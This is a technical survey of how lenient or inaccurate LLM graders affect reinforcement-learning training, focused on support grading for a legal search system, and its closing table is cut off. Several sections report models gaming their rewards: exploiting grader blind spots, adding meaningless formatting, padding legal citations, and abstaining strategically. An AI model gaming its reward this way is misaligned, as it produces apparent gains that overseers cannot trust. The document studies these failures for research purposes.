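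Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the evidence. J is 0.82 for the strict grader (0.85 − 0.03) and 0.21 for the lenient grader (0.96 − 0.75), so the lenient grader rewards good evidence only slightly more than bad.

GRPO, the training method behind Legal-R1, narrows the gap between the strict and lenient graders because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that good attempts then have an expected advantage over bad ones of J divided by that standard deviation. With 40% of attempts good, this advantage is 2.04 for a perfect grader, 1.71 for the strict one and 0.56 for the lenient one, which reduces the strict grader's lead over the lenient one from a factor of 3.9 to a factor of 3.0.

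Rad and colleagues also model how the probability of a bad attempt, p, changes during training:

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p shrinks towards zero, however small J is. If J is zero, training doesn't push p up or down, and if J is negative, training makes the system worse. In this model, then, as long as the grader is better than chance, its accuracy affects how fast the system learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". The result depends on the grader's errors being random and on training being able to continue for as long as it takes.

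### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts at the same question. If every attempt earns the same reward, each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

Of the eight attempts at the jury question, four found the direction passage and four found only the contempt passage. A grader that accepts anything on the right topic marks all eight YES. If the attempts also tie on the other parts of the reward, the model learns nothing from this question, even though half the searches failed.

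The lenient grader would produce many groups in which all eight verdicts are the same. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of finding supporting evidence, each has a 0.834 chance of a YES verdict from this grader, so the chance of eight YES verdicts is 0.834 to the eighth power, or about 23%. The strict grader almost never gives eight YES verdicts, and gives eight NO verdicts about 3% of the time. The problem grows as the system improves. Once 80% of attempts find supporting evidence, the lenient grader marks half of all groups entirely YES, compared with 17% for a perfect grader, whose all-YES groups are harmless because every attempt in them found supporting evidence.

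Real attempts at the same question aren't independent, and neither are the grader's mistakes. If it misreads the reference answer, it may misjudge every attempt in the same way. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) analyzes the case where all the good attempts in a group share one verdict and all the bad attempts share one verdict, which may be the same. With the lenient rates, a group containing both kinds would keep its correct ranking 24% of the time, have it reversed 3% of the time, and lose it 73% of the time because every attempt gets the same verdict. With independent errors, a group of four good and four bad attempts would lose its ranking only 27% of the time. The gap in average reward between good and bad attempts is 0.21 in both cases, so you can't tell from J alone how many groups lose their ranking.

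*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for rewards in general. Training is slow when a reward gives nearly the same score to the outputs a model is likely to produce, even if it ranks them accurately. The paper's lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. A less accurate reward that spreads the scores further apart can therefore train the model faster.

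### Random errors mostly slow learning

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors are equally likely for any two attempts of the same true quality. Systematic errors depend on the content of the question or the attempt, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid them.

Models can still learn when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve short Python problems, with automatic tests as the reward, and inverted the test results for a random share of groups. The model scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training on correct rewards. Inverting 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point on average and inverting 30% lowered it by two, but inverting 40% lowered it substantially. The estimates are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval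 runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Inverting the rewards for a whole group does fairly little harm, because it reverses the ranking of the attempts without scrambling it. If 20% of groups are inverted, they cancel an equal share of the 80% that are correct, which leaves 60% of the original signal on average. Errors in the rewards for individual attempts did more harm. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the final score to 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole-group errors and 0.884 for correct rewards, although only two runs tested the individual errors.

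*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty reward graders and finds similar tolerance of grading errors elsewhere, with exceptions. When Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 40% of maths questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they inverted only 30%.

False YESes also seem to harm training somewhat more than false NOs. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with different mixtures of the two errors. With J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false NOs and 14.6 when most were false YESes, against 20.8 with correct rewards. Both noisy scores are well below 20.8, although in theory noise affects only the speed of learning. Training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can leave the final model worse.

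### Errors that training can exploit

A legal grader's false YES verdicts are unlikely to be random. If the grader mistakes a shared topic for support, it will probably accept the contempt passage every time a search returns it, and the system can learn which searches return similar passages. Plesner and colleagues say their controlled tests do not cover persistent errors of this kind.

Egashira and colleagues created such blind spots on purpose. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task whose answers they could always check. With correct rewards, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mainly delayed this rise. Systematic false NOs also mainly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid whatever the grader wrongly rejected.

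Systematic false YESes were worse. In one test, the grader also accepted wrong answers numerically close to the right one. By about step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Almost every attempt then earned the full reward, so the models had no differences within each group to learn from, and accuracy stalled well below the normal level.

In other tests, the grader accepted any answer that contained a certain word. Accuracy reached only 64.3% with one word and fell to 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% for normal training. The first word usually appeared with sound working, so the model could still do the sums. The second appeared with a style of working that produced wrong answers, and training reinforced both the word and the style. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start and whether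 it tends to go with correct answers.

By that reasoning, a system trained with a grader that mistakes a shared topic for support should learn to find law on the right topic and then plateau rather than collapse. On-topic passages are common from the start and are more likely than random ones to support the answer. This prediction is based on arithmetic problems, and a legal experiment could easily contradict it.

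A grader's error rate at the start of training is a poor predictor of how well the model will turn out. When Egashira and colleagues made the grader accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. Using a perfect grader at every tenth step mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step. For legal evidence, the closest substitute for a perfect grader is an expert, so even checking every tenth step would be expensive.

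LLM graders can have similar weaknesses even when nobody introduces them deliberately. Plesner and colleagues replaced their automatic tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was the grader, the model being trained, Qwen3-8B, peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. When the smaller Qwen3-4B was the grader, Qwen3-8B peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the grader's scores kept rising. Both graders recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. There was only one run with each grader.

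Giving the grader a reference answer doesn't prevent this. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small model with access to the correct answers graded responses to school maths problems. The model being trained soon learned to add meaningless formatting that raised its grades sharply, while its accuracy on the test questions peaked early.

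The closest parallel to legal support grading comes from medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write answers that met a list of criteria, using an LLM grader to judge each criterion. They compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models, not used in training, checked the verdicts.

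Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the grader that all three checking models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the system trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving. These checks relied on models rather than people, but the models agreed with human graders about as well as humans agree with one another on similar tasks.

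Mahmoud and colleagues had another model sort 53,447 of these false verdicts by cause, and the main causes would be familiar to anyone grading legal evidence:

- In 32.9%, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. A legal grader would make the same mistake if it accepted one of the three articles needed to answer the blacklist question.
- In 21.1%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim, like the contempt passage.
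- In 16.6%, the main claim was there but a required reason, contrast or qualifier was missing, like the jury passage that leaves out the exception.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A stronger grader may therefore still need testing on the same kinds of hard cases, even if it fails them less often.

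Mahmoud and colleagues also measured several graders before training. Of all Qwen3-30B-A3B's verdicts on medical criteria, 37.1% were false YESes and only 1.0% were false NOs. The same model graded code fairly well for Plesner and colleagues, so a good record on one task is little reason to trust a grader on another.

### The case for tolerating an imperfect grader

A reward doesn't necessarily need a perfect grader. GRPO cancels out any leniency that raises all attempts' scores equally, and as long as good evidence receives a higher reward than bad evidence on average, most of what the model learns can still be right. Greater grader accuracy on a fixed test also improves the trained model less than expected. Gupta and Joshi describe a maths grader that was far more accurate than the standard software but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

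A model in training does not exploit every weakness in its grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave LLM graders eight known biases to see which a model would exploit. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Legal-R1 may have some protection because the model in training chooses the searches but cannot rewrite the statutes that the grader reads, so it mostly cannot use tricks of wording. It could still learn to collect plausible texts on the right topic.

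Limiting how far a model can move during training also helps. In the experiment with school maths problems, a KL penalty, which Legal-R1's reward also includes, prevented most of the gaming. So did gradient regularization, which steers training away from solutions where small changes to the model alter the reward sharply. With that method, a weaker grader gave the same result as a stronger grader without it. But Gupta and Joshi point out that a KL penalty also keeps a model from fully overcoming random errors, so those errors can lower its final accuracy as well as slow its training.

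Other reward terms can compensate for a bad support verdict. For Legal-R1, Pang and colleagues gave answer accuracy a weight of 1.00 and support a weight of 0.32. With these weights, a false YES alone cannot lift a wrong answer above a correct one if both terms run from 0 to 1. With the lenient rates, supporting evidence would add an average of only 0.07 to the reward (0.32 × 0.21), compared with 0.26 with the strict rates. A lenient grader would then do limited harm, but it would also do little to reward supporting evidence, which is what the developers added it to do.

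This compensation works best when the system needs the right law to answer correctly. If it can answer from memory, the accuracy term rewards good and bad searches alike, so only the support verdict can separate them. The accuracy term therefore does least to offset a lenient grader's errors on the questions where a developer most needs the grader to tell good evidence from bad.

### Evidence from legal training

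Most of these experiments used maths or coding tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that used a faulty grader to train a system that acts over many steps, as a legal search agent does.

Two legal studies show models gaming a reward, though neither reward was an LLM's verdict on retrieved evidence. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted surface features of legal writing, such as citations, Latin terms and formal structure. As the reward rose, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must have been doing something else, which the paper's subtitle calls "strategic abstention".

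*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a more sensible reward, for citing authentic statutes. It trained two versions of a legal model from the same fine-tuned checkpoint on the same data, one with a fixed reward and the other with a schedule that changed the reward's role during training. The fixed reward produced a higher citation score but worse performance on the legal task. The study also tracked how often the model repeated each correct statute, to separate padding from real improvement, and concluded that the model had learned to game the fixed reward.

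By contrast, Chen and colleagues found in a sentencing experiment that adding an LLM's support scores to the reward made predictions more accurate. They did not repeat the training with a more lenient grader, so it is unclear how much worse the grader could have been before the benefit disappeared.

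## Experiments that measure leniency and find its causes

Most controlled experiments on leniency come from outside law. Researchers have had language models grade web search results, quiz answers and feedback on code, and compared the verdicts with human ones. Some experiments also change one thing at a time, such as the words in a passage, to find what causes a false YES.

### How often graders say YES too easily

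In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open-weight models on two collections from TREC, a series of search evaluations. Each item pairs a short web query with a passage that a human assessor graded from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The models gave a binary verdict in one test and a grade from 0 to 3 in another. For the binary test, Yu and colleagues counted human grades of 2 and 3 as YES. A passage that is only related to the query gets a 1 and counts as NO, so this test is closer to measuring support than the word "relevance" suggests.

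The table shows the binary results on the 2019 collection.

| Grader | False YES, share of all items | False NO, share of all items | Kappa | Implied true positive rate | Implied true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.8% | 3.7% | 0.25 | 86% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 11.1% | 0.30 | 59% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 7.5% | 0.37 | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 20.6% | 6.1% | 0.42 | 77% | 72% |

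The last two columns follow from the others, though Yu and colleagues do not report them. The errors and kappas of all four models fit a base rate of about 27% positive cases. Qwen-3-8B wrongly rejected 6.1% of all cases, out of the 27% that were positive, so its true positive rate was about 77%. It wrongly accepted 20.6% of all cases, out of the 73% that were negative, so its true negative rate was about 72%.

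All four models gave more false YESes than false NOs, partly because 73% of the passages were not relevant, which left far more chances for a false YES. Qwen-3-8B was almost as good at rejecting irrelevant passages as at recognising relevant ones, and Llama was better at rejecting than at recognising. Only Gemma leaned heavily towards YES. The mix of passages still affects how far users can trust a YES. About half of Qwen-3-8B's YESes were false, rising to about two-thirds on the 2020 collection, where the implied share of relevant passages is only about 15%.

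These figures are relevant because Pang and colleagues also use a Qwen3-8B model as Legal-R1's reward grader. The figures do not measure that grader's error on law, because Yu and colleagues used everyday web queries, short passages and their own prompt, and gave their graders no reference answer.

Discarding low-confidence verdicts may not catch many false YESes, because models can be nearly as confident when they are wrong. Yu and colleagues recorded the probability that each model assigned to its chosen label. When Qwen-3-8B graded the 2019 passages from 0 to 3, its average confidence was 0.977 for true YESes and 0.976 for false ones. With binary verdicts, every model's average confidence was above 0.95 whether it was right or wrong.

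Yu and colleagues found a different kind of failure when they asked each model which of two passages was better, then asked again with the order reversed. On the 2019 collection, Qwen-3-8B contradicted itself on 45% of pairs, but when it chose the same passage both times, it was right 93% of the time. A reward based on such comparisons would often give no signal, but would seldom reward the worse passage.

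Jain and colleagues found that LLM graders of code feedback were lenient, and the base rate cannot explain this because nearly all of the feedback was good. Six models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, and human experts judged about 5,500 of the comments valid and 450 invalid. Fourteen models then graded the comments, and most had a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%. A grader with exactly those rates would accept about 340 invalid comments and reject about 220 valid ones, even though there were twelve times as many valid comments as invalid ones.

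Jain and colleagues' prompt told the graders to find the mistakes in the student's program, compare it with a corrected version and only then assess the feedback. It also included a worked example. Even with this guidance, more than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 models, so a vote among them could not have caught those comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but recognised the fewest valid ones, 83.8%.

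An older study offers a way to describe leniency that doesn't depend on the base rate. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had models mark quiz answers against reference answers. The task was easy for people, whose verdicts matched the majority of human markers 98.5% of the time. Thakur and colleagues assume that a grader reaches the right verdict with probability P_c. The rest of the time it says "correct" with probability P_+, whatever the answer. This gives:

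true positive rate = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+

true negative rate = P_c + (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_+)

P_c equals the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1, which is Youden's J, the measure of how well a reward separates good evidence from bad. P_+ describes whether the grader leans toward accepting or rejecting when its verdict doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, and 0.5 means no lean. GPT-4 Turbo had a P_c of 0.87 and a P_+ of 0.69, which imply a true positive rate of 96% and a true negative rate of 91%. Llama-2 70B had a P_c of 0.66 and a P_+ of 0.99, which imply that it accepted nearly every right answer and about a third of the wrong ones.

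These models are now old, but the description is still useful. A developer can improve P_c only by making the grader better at the task, while changing the threshold or prompt might be enough to move P_+.

### Shared vocabulary

A false YES has at least four plausible causes: shared vocabulary, partial support mistaken for full support, knowledge from training, and the wording of the prompt. Researchers have varied vocabulary and prompts directly. The evidence on partial support comes mainly from classifying graders' mistakes, and experiments on knowledge from training have mostly found false NOs.

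The best-known test of whether vocabulary misleads graders uses a form of keyword stuffing, an old trick for raising web pages in search rankings. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) compared nine models with human assessors and read the cases where they disagreed. The passages that models wrongly accepted often repeated the query's words without answering it. For the query "business architect role definition", GPT-4 accepted a passage that only listed questions about business architects.

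Alaofi and colleagues then made 100-word passages of random words and inserted the query at a random point. The correct grade for these passages is always 0. With the simplest of three prompts, GPT-4 gave about 26% of them a 3, the top grade. GPT-4o gave the random-word passages an average grade of 0.00. Inserting the query into real passages that did not answer it raised GPT-4o's average grade to 0.16, while Command-R's average reached 1.39. Several of the affected models agreed with human assessors about as well as assessors agree with one another, so their good kappa scores did not reveal the weakness.

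A passage that contains the words of a query usually has something to do with its meaning too. Yu and colleagues separated the two. They took passages that both the human assessor and the grader had rejected and added one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", they used three versions:

- Meaning without the words: a sentence saying that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger throughout their lives.
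- Words without the meaning: a sentence saying that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping.
- The query itself.

The sentence with the right meaning answers the query, so the grade should rise sharply, but most models gave a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. The sentence with only the words should change nothing, but it raised Gemma's grades about as much as a real answer did. Qwen-3-8B's grades mostly stayed at 0. When the query itself was inserted, Gemma gave most passages the top grade, while Mistral and Qwen were relatively robust.

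Shared vocabulary is therefore a proven cause of false YESes, though its effect is much stronger in some models than in others. Neither study used legal texts, but in law a lack of shared vocabulary could also cause false NOs. If a tenant asks about being thrown out of a flat and the statute uses the term "recovery of possession", a grader that relies on matching words could undervalue the statute. It might also overvalue a practical guide that uses the tenant's question as a heading.

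Length also affects grades. Yu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to shorten or lengthen passages and to check that the meaning was unchanged. All four models gave the shorter versions lower grades. Lengthening passages raised low grades but sometimes lowered high ones. Switching between active and passive voice made almost no difference. If legal graders behave the same way, a one-sentence provision could score worse than a page of commentary on it. These results call for some caution, because a shortened passage can lose a detail that matters, and the model that rewrote the passages also checked them.

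### Partial support that passes for full support

Graders are much better at spotting a wrong answer than an incomplete one. Thakur and colleagues sorted the errors in 900 quiz answers by type. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, and Llama-3 70B rejected 97%. They rejected 34% and 23%, respectively, of the answers that gave only part of what was needed. In one example, the question was to name five Tudor monarchs, and the answer was "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", which does not say which Edward or which Mary. The no-exception passage in the jury example has a similar defect, because it gives most of the rule but leaves out one necessary detail.

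More recent models make the same kind of mistake. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as graders of computer-use agents, which carry out tasks by operating websites and desktop programs. The graders judged whether each of 1,019 recorded runs had completed its task. They wrongly accepted runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected them, and even for the strongest graders the ratio was about two to one. Failed runs made up 57% of the total, which explains only a little of this imbalance. Accepting an incomplete task accounted for two-thirds of all errors and was the most common error for every model.

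Sun, Cheng and colleagues also looked for the cause of the leniency. Removing the agent's written account of its thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the graders' verdicts, while changing the screenshots altered only 5–7%. The graders relied heavily on what the agent wrote, so a confident claim of success at the end of a failed run could mislead them. A legal grader that read a system's summary of a case instead of the case itself would face a similar risk.

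In law, the missing part is often a qualifier such as "usually" or "may". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested how 29 models handle such words. In a typical prompt, the premise is that someone might be at a party, and the question is whether that person will probably be there. The correct answer is "No", because the conclusion is stronger than the premise. Every invalid conclusion in the benchmark overstates its premise, for instance by turning "probably" into "certain".

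On questions without negation, Qwen3-8B accepted 92.5% of the valid conclusions and 61.4% of the invalid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99.4% of the valid ones and 35.2% of the invalid ones. Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.7% and 2.0%, so a language model need not overlook qualifiers. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and some models might do better with it on. These are logic questions about parties, but a legal grader would make the same mistake if it accepted a source saying that a court "may" do something as support for an answer saying that it "will".

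### Knowledge from training

If a grader learned an answer in training, it may fail to detect that the passage doesn't contain it. Xu, Bansal and colleagues built ContextualJudgeBench (2025) to test how well graders assess answers against supplied material. Researchers can also study the problem by supplying material that contradicts what the grader learned.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, did this with general-knowledge questions. The graders had to mark each answer against a reference answer, and the researchers replaced some of the references with wrong ones. A grader that followed its instructions would accept an answer that matched a wrong reference, regardless of any factual knowledge from its training.

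Many graders failed to follow reference answers that conflicted with what they had learned in training. On a set of science questions, replacing the references with random alternatives cut GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8% and Qwen3-30B's from 98.6% to 49.3%. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering fell only to 85.2%, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on each of the four question sets. When the wrong reference matched the grader's own mistaken belief, the loss almost disappeared, which is good evidence that the conflict with training knowledge caused the errors, rather than the difficulty of the task. *Task Matters* (2025) reports the same tendency in GPT-4o, based on a hand check of 50 examples.

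The largest losses came from false NOs, in which the grader rejected an answer even though it matched the wrong reference. After a change in the law, a legal grader trained on the old version of a provision could likewise reject the current text as support for an updated reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that fast-changing facts caused less trouble, presumably because training fixes them less firmly in the model. A famous rule that a legislature has just amended could be the hardest case, because the old version will have appeared many times in the training data.

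A grader might instead give a false YES because it has learned that judges usually deal with publicity through directions, and reads that rule into the contempt passage, which does not mention it. The swapped references do not test this, since the grader never has to check whether a passage contains the answer. A direct test would be to delete the supporting sentence from each passage and check whether the grader outputs YES more often for well-known rules than for obscure ones.

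None of this is a reason to withhold the reference answer. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), the October benchmark, not the collection of the same name by Franzone and colleagues, found that reference answers significantly improved graders' choices between legal answers. It attributes the gain to statutes and precedents, which tend to give legal questions a more definite answer.

### The wording of the prompt

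The same model can be lenient or strict on the same passages, depending on the prompt. Alaofi and colleagues tested three prompts on passages of which human assessors had marked 33% relevant. GPT-4 marked 53% relevant when the prompt only described the grades, 31% when it also asked for an explanation, and 57% when it asked how useful the passage would be for writing a report. Asking for an explanation therefore removed GPT-4's leniency, but it raised GPT-4o's share from 32% with the simplest prompt to 38%.

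Longer instructions do not reliably help either. Thakur and colleagues found that detailed guidelines slightly improved the best graders' agreement with people but reduced that of the weaker graders, perhaps because the weaker ones could not follow so many instructions at once. Legal graders built on small models may have the same problem, since instructions that cover jurisdiction, authority, exceptions and dates will be long.

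Asking a grader whether a passage supports an answer is safer than asking whether it fails to support it. In Hasan and colleagues' tests, average accuracy stayed between 68% and 71% across five ways of asking whether a conclusion holds, but fell to 29% for questions beginning "Does it not follow that". People can hear such a question as an invitation to agree, and the models may have learned to read it the same way.

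A legal developer who needs a YES or NO could try asking for a grade and setting the threshold afterwards. When Yu and colleagues asked for grades from 0 to 3 and counted 2 and 3 as YES, they found less overrating than when they asked for a binary verdict directly. One possible reason is that the word "relevant" leaves the threshold vague, whereas a scale has a separate grade for passages that are merely related. Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that binary verdicts inflate less. On the 2019 collection, Qwen-3-8B overrated 47.0% of passages when it graded them from 0 to 3, compared with 20.6% when it gave a binary verdict. But a four-point scale offers more ways to be slightly too generous, and most of the errors were small.

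### Graders that lean towards NO

Leniency is common but not universal. In Hasan and colleagues' tests, 15 models leaned towards "Yes" and 14 towards "No". They measured the lean as accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "Yes" minus accuracy on those whose correct answer is "No". The lean was +0.28 for Qwen3-8B and −0.39 for Qwen3-14B, so a grader could be lenient while the next larger model in its family was strict. Hasan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Braun, which asked language models nearly 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts and found a lean towards "No" in English.

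Some recent models are also strict when they grade whole tasks, and Sun, Cheng and colleagues count GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 among them. Haiku correctly identified 80.9% of the successful runs and 87.2% of the failed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly balanced, at 91.1% and 88.9%, but both rates fell to about 70% on a set of especially deceptive runs.

A grader that leans slightly towards YES can still produce more false NOs than false YESes. Thakur and colleagues found this among their best graders, which had a P_+ above 0.5. This can happen when most of the answers are right, because the grader then has more chances to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. With GPT-4 Turbo's implied rates, false NOs become the more common error once about 70% of the answers are right.

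Some graders are strict on legal answers too. The strict grader's rates in the earlier filter example come from comparing its grades of such answers with lawyers' grades.

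## Human and LLM verdicts compared in general search evaluation

The largest comparison of human and LLM verdicts on support comes from web search. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a yearly series of evaluations called the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Research teams run their systems on the same questions and documents, and NIST-trained assessors grade the results. Since 2024, TREC's RAG Track has asked teams for written answers whose sentences cite the passages that support them.

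### The 2024 support study

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on 45 submissions that answered 36 questions from Bing's search logs. Each item paired one sentence of an answer with the first passage it cited. The claim was therefore a sentence that a system had written, not a reference answer. Otherwise the task was that of a support grader. There were three labels:

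- Full support: the passage supports all of the information in the sentence.
- Partial support: it supports some of the information but not the rest.
- No support: it supports none of it.

The prompt warned GPT-4o that fluent statements can contain slight inaccuracies and told it to check everything in the statement. It also suggested testing whether one could accurately put "according to the citation" before the statement. GPT-4o returned only a label.

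For 22 questions, the assessors graded without seeing GPT-4o's labels. For the other 14, they saw the labels and could change them.

When the assessors labelled from scratch, GPT-4o chose the same label as they did for 56% of 6,742 items. The table compares their labels. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues report the totals for each label and several of the cells, and the rest follow by subtraction.

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
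|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Assessor: partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| Assessor: none | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges, giving the higher label on 30.8% of items and the lower one on 13.2%. Kappa was about 0.33.

A developer who needs a YES or NO verdict has to decide whether "partial" support counts as YES. If only full support counts, GPT-4o has a true positive rate of about 74% and a true negative rate of about 73%. If partial support also counts, the rates are about 93% and 40%. The true negative rate drops because GPT-4o often chose "partial" where the assessor saw no support. This was the most common disagreement, and it sometimes happened because the passage merely shared a theme with the sentence. A legal grader that must find support for the whole reference answer should treat "partial" as NO, but at these rates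 GPT-4o would still accept about a quarter of the passages that an assessor would reject.

### Why editing a label inflates agreement

When the assessors could see GPT-4o's label, exact agreement rose to 72%. The increase may reflect assessors leaving the label unchanged when they were unsure about a borderline passage, rather than better grading by GPT-4o. If assessors working alone would match GPT-4o 56% of the time, deferring to it on a little over a third of the remaining items would raise agreement to 72%.

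The changes fit this explanation. The share of items that GPT-4o labeled "partial" and the assessor labeled "none" fell from 15.1% to about 8.5%. The share that GPT-4o labeled "full" and the assessor labeled "none" hardly changed, going from 5.9% to 6.3%. Assessors apparently still corrected what they saw as obvious mistakes but accepted more of the doubtful labels.

Other explanations are possible. The two conditions used different questions, and the second set may have been easier. A label can also help assessors by prompting them to look again at a line they missed. Separating these effects would require grading the same items both ways, so the figure for grading from scratch is the safer estimate of how much GPT-4o and the assessors agree.

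### When the assessor is wrong

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues also asked another person to grade 537 of the items on which GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed. For items from the first condition, this person chose GPT-4o's label 51% of the time and the assessor's 31%. In one case, the assessor had marked "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, even though the passage said exactly that. Assessors also made the opposite mistake, marking a sentence as fully supported when the passage said nothing about it, perhaps because they already knew the topic.

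Some of GPT-4o's apparent leniency is therefore human error. If the extra person had accepted every label on which GPT-4o and the assessors agreed, they would have matched GPT-4o on about 78% of all items and the assessors on about 70%. But these figures rely on one person's judgments, and the sample included only disagreements, so it leaves out any items on which GPT-4o and the assessor made the same mistake.

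A second model is a poor substitute for that extra person, because two models may agree when both make the same mistakes. Llama 3.1 405B graded the same disputed items, and on those from the first condition its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors.

People also disagree on simpler tasks. *Accelerating Inference of Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Sparse Context Selection* (2024) reports that three raters judged each of 500 passages retrieved for ordinary factual questions, and all three agreed on 351 of them (70%). A 75% match with one person's labels may be close to the best a grader can achieve.

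### The 2025 track

The 2025 track replaced short queries with multi-sentence descriptions of an information need, and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-OSS-120B as the support grader. Franzone and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B to label their legal answers. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compare the model's scores with those of NIST's assessors on 17 of these descriptions. A sentence with a citation scores 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and a system's score is the average.

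GPT-OSS-120B gave nearly every system a higher score than the assessors did, often by more than 0.1. The top system scored 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.84 with the assessors, and another scored 0.80 and 0.49. The two sets of scores still ranked the systems similarly, and Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-120B is a reliable substitute for human assessors when scoring whole systems. They do not report how often it agreed with the assessors on individual sentences, which a developer would need to know before using it as a filter.

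They do report agreement figures for relevance, which the track graded on a five-point scale. The best of 36 automatic submissions, also from GPT-OSS-120B, matched the assessor's grade on only 34% of passages, with a kappa of 0.21. Yet grades from a group of five models, including GPT-OSS-120B, produced a ranking of search systems close to the one from human grades.

### Agreement on items and agreement on systems

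Weak agreement on passages can coexist with strong agreement on systems because averaging hides errors. Item-level agreement asks whether the grader and a person give the same verdict on the same passage. System-level agreement asks whether their verdicts, averaged over many questions, put the systems in the same order. Researchers usually measure the second with Kendall's tau:

tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

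Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the 2024 support study, tau was above 0.79, so at most about one pair of systems in ten was ranked in a different order, even though GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed on 44% of the items graded from scratch.

The lenient grader from the earlier filter example has a true positive rate of 0.96 and a true negative rate of 0.25. Suppose it grades three systems whose passages truly support the reference answer 20%, 50% and 80% of the time.

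| System | Passages that truly support the answer | Passages marked YES | Precision after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 79% | 24% |
| B | 50% | 86% | 56% |
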